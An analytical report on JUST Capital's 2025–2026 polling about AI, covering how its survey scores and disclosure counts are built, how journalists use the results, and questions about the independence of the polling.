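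In Wave 2, 77% of the public, 72% of investors and 74% of corporate leaders said companies should pay the full electricity costs of new data center infrastructure and its operation. About three-quarters of the public and investors also said companies should pay local taxes without special breaks, but only 53% of corporate leaders agreed.

In a separate 2026 poll, JUST Capital found that 47% of Americans opposed data centers and 39% favored them. Opposition rose only to 49% for a data center ten miles away. Whittaker contrasted this with a Gallup poll from May in which 71% opposed one in their area. Counting everyone without a firm view as opposed would raise the ten-mile figure to 63%, so indecision can't explain the whole difference. The distance might explain it, because many people wouldn't consider a data center ten miles away to be in their area.

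### The National AI Monitor

For its *National AI Monitor*, JUST Capital has Harris ask people seven questions, mostly about how AI has already affected them, whereas most of its quarterly questions are about what AI will do to society. One Monitor question covers AI's overall effect on the respondent so far, and five cover its effects on them as a worker, customer, community member and investor, and through the environment. The last is about the future. "Investor" here means anyone with savings or a retirement account, not the professionals in the quarterly survey. Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", with a separate "I don't know" option. After every question but the last, they explain their answer in their own words.

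As a formula, the Monitor's score for each question is

score = 100 × (positive − negative) / (all respondents − don't know)

If 40 people out of 100 are positive, 20 are negative, 10 are neutral and 30 don't know, the score is 40 − 20 = +20. Leaving out the 30 who don't know raises it to 100 × 20/70, or about +29. Excluding these people never turns a positive score negative, but it moves scores further from zero, most of all on the questions where people are least sure. A score can also change between months because some undecided people have formed a view, even if nobody has changed their mind.

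For the first edition, Harris surveyed 1,008 adults in mid-August 2026. JUST Capital reported in September that 56% felt a positive effect from AI overall and 21% a negative one. At work, 57% felt a positive effect and 9% a negative one. The environment was the only area where more people felt a negative effect (40%) than a positive one (23%). As investors, 42% said AI had had no effect on them. Subtracting the negative percentages from the positive ones gives +35 overall, +48 for work and −17 for the environment. If those percentages include people who answered "I don't know", the official scores are further from zero.

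Harris interviewed people for the September edition from September 30 to October 2. None of the changes since August were statistically significant, and people were again less positive about the future than about the present. On December 4, JUST Capital's polling page still listed this edition as the latest, although the Monitor is supposed to be monthly.

Whittaker took the results as evidence against the "assumption that Americans are against AI". But *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a negative result from another October survey, of more than 7,300 adults, by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Its index stood at 42 out of 100, and respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. The two results are compatible because the index covers AI's expected effects on the country, while the Monitor mostly covers personal experience so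 far, and someone whose job has become easier can still expect AI to leave fewer jobs for other people.

The same split between personal and national effects appears among young adults. In August, Harris surveyed 1,007 people aged 18 to 25 for JUST Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026). It found that 42% expected AI to do more good than harm for them personally, while 32% expected more good for the country and 42% expected more harm. Among recent graduates, 47% were concerned that AI would make it harder to get an entry-level job in their field, and 24% were starting a business or considering it because of concerns about AI. Whittaker's newsletter attributed the 47% figure to all 1,007 respondents, but it applies only to the graduates, a smaller group with a wider margin of error. Young women were more worried than young men about AI cutting entry-level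 jobs in their field; 45% of women said they were not concerned, compared with 56% of men.

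## How the polling becomes company scores and enters public debate

JUST Capital uses polling to decide which AI practices to look for in companies' public documents. In March 2026 it surveyed 2,012 adults on the relative importance of 14 AI issues. According to JUST Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* (2026), the top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Using AI to make advances in health, education and engineering ranked above workforce disruption and environmental impact.

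### Ranking issues with max-diff

On a 1 to 10 scale, a respondent can give every issue a 9. Max-diff prevents this by showing people short lists and asking for the most and least important issue on each. Suppose someone sees every possible list of three from four issues:

| List shown | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, human control, privacy | Harm | Privacy |
| Harm, human control, community investment | Harm | Community investment |
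| Harm, privacy, community investment | Harm | Community investment |
| Human control, privacy, community investment | Human control | Community investment |

A simple score for each issue is

score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

Each issue appears three times. Harm scores 3/3 = +1, human control +1/3, privacy −1/3 and community investment −1, which gives this person's full ranking. Fourteen issues make 364 possible lists of three, too many for one person to answer, so pollsters show each person a selection and combine the answers with a statistical model.

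The scores are only relative, so someone who thinks all four issues are vital could get the same scores as someone who thinks they are all trivial. JUST Capital concluded from the March survey that public support for AI is "conditional" on companies showing that they manage its risks. That may be true, but a ranking of priorities doesn't measure whether better risk management would change anyone's support.

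### From 14 issues to nine disclosure points

JUST Capital then turned the public's priorities into nine yes-or-no disclosure points. Its staff drew on existing rules and standards, including the EU AI Act, and asked some Russell 1000 companies for feedback. Between March and August 2026, the staff reviewed 1,002 of the largest US companies, using company documents and reputable news sources. The table compares the results with those of a smaller spring review that covered some of the same practices.

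| Disclosure point | What the company must have made public | 110 companies, spring 2026 | 1,002 companies, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Board-level oversight of AI | 50% | 26% |
| Data protection | AI principles that mention personal data or privacy | 34% | 23% |
| Human oversight | AI principles that mention keeping humans in charge | 25% | 14% |
| Upskilling | AI training for its workforce | 35% | 13% |
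| Harm prevention | AI principles that address harm, deception or manipulation | 15% | 10% |
| Community investment | Help for outside communities to benefit from AI or adapt to it | Not reported | 9% |
| Executive leadership | A top executive role dedicated to AI | Not reported | 7% |
| Impact on jobs | Changes in headcount or roles that it attributes to AI | Not reported | 5% |
| Anti-surveillance | A ban on using its products for mass surveillance or similar abuses | Not reported | 1% |

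Unlike JUST Capital's annual ranking, the AI count does not weight issues by how much they matter to the public. Harm prevention was among the public's top three priorities, but a company with only a harm-prevention policy gets one point, while a company with a board committee on AI and a chief AI officer gets two. Companies get no points for disclosing environmental impact or the use of AI to advance health, education or engineering.

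### Three reviews of company disclosure

At the end of 2024, JUST Capital published its first review, *4 Trends We're Tracking* (2024), which examined the latest public disclosures of the top 100 companies in its ranking. Seventy-six mentioned AI, one of them 260 times. Half of the 76 discussed ethical AI, and about a quarter described AI as adding to what their workers can do. None mentioned replacing workers with AI. JUST Capital cautioned that disclosures "may not tell the complete story". A company planning layoffs would have little reason to announce them in such disclosures.

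The spring 2026 review covered 104 highly ranked companies and six "hyperscalers", JUST Capital's term for the companies that build or run AI at the largest scale. Only 37% of the 110 companies had published principles for responsible AI. Most of those mentioned privacy, but only 16 mentioned preventing harm or deception.

In August, JUST Capital extended the count to 1,002 companies. It found that 498 had disclosed nothing on any of the nine points and 244 had disclosed one. Salesforce was the only company with all nine. JUST Capital published the number of companies at each score, from which the average follows:

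(244×1 + 111×2 + 63×3 + 38×4 + 23×5 + 14×6 + 7×7 + 3×8 + 1×9) / 1,002 = 1,088 / 1,002 ≈ 1.1 points

Technology companies averaged about 2.0 points and construction and materials companies about 0.3. Even in technology, 48 of 156 companies had no points.

The spring group consisted mostly of companies that JUST Capital already rated highly, while the August group included almost every large company, so the lower percentages in August don't mean that companies had become more secretive. The highly rated companies were far ahead on training but only five percentage points ahead on harm prevention. An earlier newsletter, *An Early Measure of JUST AI*, had also noted that companies with AI training tended to rank higher overall. A high overall rank seems to be a better sign that a company trains its staff in AI than that it has a policy on AI harm, although the criteria may have changed between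 the two reviews.

### What the scores can show

JUST Capital deliberately made the criteria broad, arguing that a stricter standard would miss much of what companies are doing. It called the count "a first look at a fast-moving area". That is reasonable for a first count, but it makes low scores more informative than high ones. If half of all large companies can't meet even an easy standard, we can be fairly confident that disclosure is rare. A score of nine is harder to interpret, because a company can earn the same point for one sentence about human oversight in a set of principles as for a detailed system of checks.

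The jobs item is the hardest to interpret. A company gets the point if it has publicly linked layoffs to AI or announced new AI roles. This is a reasonable measure of openness about AI's effect on headcount, but it can't show whether a company treats its workers well. A company that used AI without changing its headcount would not get the point. The 5% of companies with this point could be mostly cutting jobs or mostly adding them.

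The anti-surveillance item is narrower than its name suggests. In Mehta (2026), *Exclusive poll reveals Americans worried about AI-fueled job loss*, a Fast Company column, JUST Capital counted 234 of 933 companies (about 25%) that had promised not to sell user data in any context. Only 1% got the anti-surveillance point, probably because the item covers what customers may do with a company's products, not what the company does with its own data.

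The larger limitation is that the nine points measure what a company discloses, not what it does. A company can publish a policy it ignores, or train its staff well without disclosing it. When Anthropic filed to go public in autumn 2026, Whittaker applied some of JUST Capital's measures to it in a newsletter. JUST Capital found that Anthropic disclosed human oversight of its models, board oversight of AI and a commitment against mass surveillance. But Anthropic had also warned in its filing that without appropriate safeguards its product could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The nine points don't measure whether a company's safeguards are strong enough for the risk.

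Companies disclose AI risks much more readily than AI commitments. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies reported AI-related risks in their annual filings, up from 12% in 2023. US securities rules require listed companies to describe material risks, but no comparable rule requires them to publish a policy on human oversight. Describing risks also helps protect companies if investors later sue.

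### Why other counts of board oversight differ

Two firms that advise investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings have also counted companies with board oversight of AI. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found it at 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%. Glass Lewis found it at 54% of the S&P 100, according to Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*. JUST Capital's figure is 26%.

Company size probably explains most of the difference. The S&P 100 contains very large companies, while ISS included thousands of smaller ones. If all 245 companies in ISS's count were among the thousand or so that JUST Capital reviewed, the rate in that group would be about 24%, close to JUST Capital's 26%. Some of the 245 are surely smaller, so other differences must matter too. ISS used data from January 2026, and JUST Capital collected its data later, using broad criteria and a wide range of sources.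 Glass Lewis had the highest figure of the three, even though it looked only at 2025 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, and using so few sources should have lowered its figure.

### Selling the comparison back to companies

JUST Capital has added the results to Just Intelligence, its data product for companies. Russell 1000 companies can use it to compare their AI disclosures with public expectations and with their peers' disclosures. The product has paying subscribers. JUST Capital has also revised its annual ranking after companies asked for "more actionable insights".

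This gives JUST Capital a reason to keep on good terms with the companies it measures, some of which also commented on the disclosure points before the count. The published results show no obvious leniency, since half of the companies got zero. The risk is greater for later editions, because a company can easily gain a point by adding a sentence to a policy, and one that can see which points it lacks may do only that. Average scores could then rise without much change in how companies use AI.

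### Who uses the polling

Business journalists have been the most visible users of the polling. Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025) covered the first results that October, focusing on how to divide AI's profits. Whittaker told Semafor that investors were "giving business leaders permission to focus on safety and social stability". That is a generous reading of answers from about a hundred conference guests, who said they were concerned and wanted money spent on safety. Their answers don't show that they would accept lower returns or vote their shares differently.

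CNBC, Quartz and TechRadar's *Corporate leaders and investors enthusiastic about AI* reported on the full Wave 1 results in December. CNBC wrote that 59% of corporate leaders said companies should spend up to 5% of their AI investment on safety, but Quartz described the same finding as what most executives plan to spend, which is a stronger claim.

In April 2026, JUST Capital gave the Wave 2 results to Fast Company as an exclusive. Mehta reported that 66% of Americans expected AI to be a net positive, "up eight points" since the fall. The column omitted JUST Capital's footnote warning that the two waves had surveyed different groups.

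Some of these outlets also work with JUST Capital. CNBC announces the annual rankings jointly with JUST Capital, which is also a partner of the Fortune 500 Innovation Forum. Fortune disclosed that partnership beside an article by Whittaker (2026), *Americans worry capitalism won't work for them in the AI era*. Because of these ties, some of the coverage is weak evidence of independent interest in the polling, though the ties don't make it wrong.

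In the Fortune article, Whittaker used the autumn survey to argue that the real story of AI at work may be "a revolution of reskilling and internal mobility". He reported that 52% of corporate leaders had redefined or transitioned roles in the past year, while 15% had laid off workers. Both figures come from executives describing their own decisions, and the same company can do both. He also wrote that about 180 of the 500 largest US employers had publicly reported AI-related actions affecting workers since December 2025, and 161 of them had announced actions meant to support workers. JUST Capital plans to follow such announcements in a Corporate AI Tracker, due in late 2026. As with the nine points, companies choose what to announce, and they have more reason to publicize a training program than a hiring freeze.

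After the November 2026 midterm elections, Whittaker wrote that Americans had voted for economic and political systems that work better for them, and that JUST Capital's data "have been showing this for a while". He treated the votes on data centers as confirming the National AI Monitor's negative score for the environment. Of 41 local ballot measures, all but one of the reported results went against development. JUST Capital's own poll on data centers had found more divided opinion (47% opposed, 39% in favor), but places that hold such votes probably have more opposition than the country as a whole. Whittaker also wrote that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the Wall Street Journal's description of the exit poll, quoted in the same newsletter, mentioned only data centers.

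JUST Capital also presents its work directly to companies. In June 2026 its chief research officer and its head of survey research spoke at an event on AI and workers held by BSR, a sustainable business network, according to BSR's *Anticipating AI Impacts on Workers and Opportunities for Business Leaders* (2026).

The polling's direct influence on policy is harder to establish. Wenger describes two developments that overlap with JUST Capital's work. An advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, and shareholders submitted nine proposals about companies' use of AI in the 2025 season, the same number as in 2024. Wenger doesn't mention JUST Capital, and her evidence of what investors want comes from Glass Lewis's own surveys, in which 65% of US investors said all companies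 should clearly disclose board oversight of AI. JUST Capital's polling may have influenced lawmakers or shareholders in other ways, but the clearest evidence of its use comes from journalism, business events and JUST Capital's own publications.

### Paul Tudor Jones and the polling's independence

Jones was warning about AI months before JUST Capital began its first AI survey. On May 6, 2025, he told CNBC that AI threatened humanity within our lifetime and raised the possibility of it killing half of all people within 20 years, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*. A month later, in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025), he urged politicians to consider how best to regulate AI.

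In May 2026 he went further, calling AI the "greatest challenge that has ever faced humanity" and saying that the US was already late in regulating it (Aesop Academy, 2026). He wanted the law to require watermarks on AI-generated content. In the same interview he said that he had recently bought more AI stocks and expected their prices to keep rising for another year or two (investingLive, 2026). He therefore stands to profit from AI's growth, which the rules he supports could slow.

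JUST Capital's questions cover many of the same subjects, including safety, job losses, regulation and watermarking. This is only weak evidence of his influence, because other pollsters ask about most of these subjects too. Outside suppliers provide the respondents, but JUST Capital designs the surveys, so any influence would most likely affect which questions it asks and how it words them. The August poll on slowing AI, whose main question was one-sided, deserves the most suspicion because JUST Capital both designed and ran it, using Harris's online tool.

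Other results fit Jones's view less well. Respondents ranked loss of control, the risk closest to his most serious warnings, well below misinformation and malicious use. JUST Capital also tends to emphasize good news about AI. On November 18 it released an October edition of the National AI Monitor, which was still missing from its polling page on December 4. The overall score was +42, up from +35 in August, and the score for the environment had risen from −17 to −9. JUST Capital announced that Americans' experiences were improving or steady on every measure, "contrary to the popular narrative". It also reported that only the changes since August for communities, investments and the environment were statistically significant.

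Neither Jones's warnings nor his endorsement therefore establishes whether the polling is biased or sound. When the Monitor launched in September, JUST Capital quoted him calling it an "unbiased, objective assessment". Better evidence comes from unconnected pollsters, who have reported similar findings on the pace of AI. Checking the Monitor itself is harder, because JUST Capital provides its weighting variables and subgroup sample sizes only on request.
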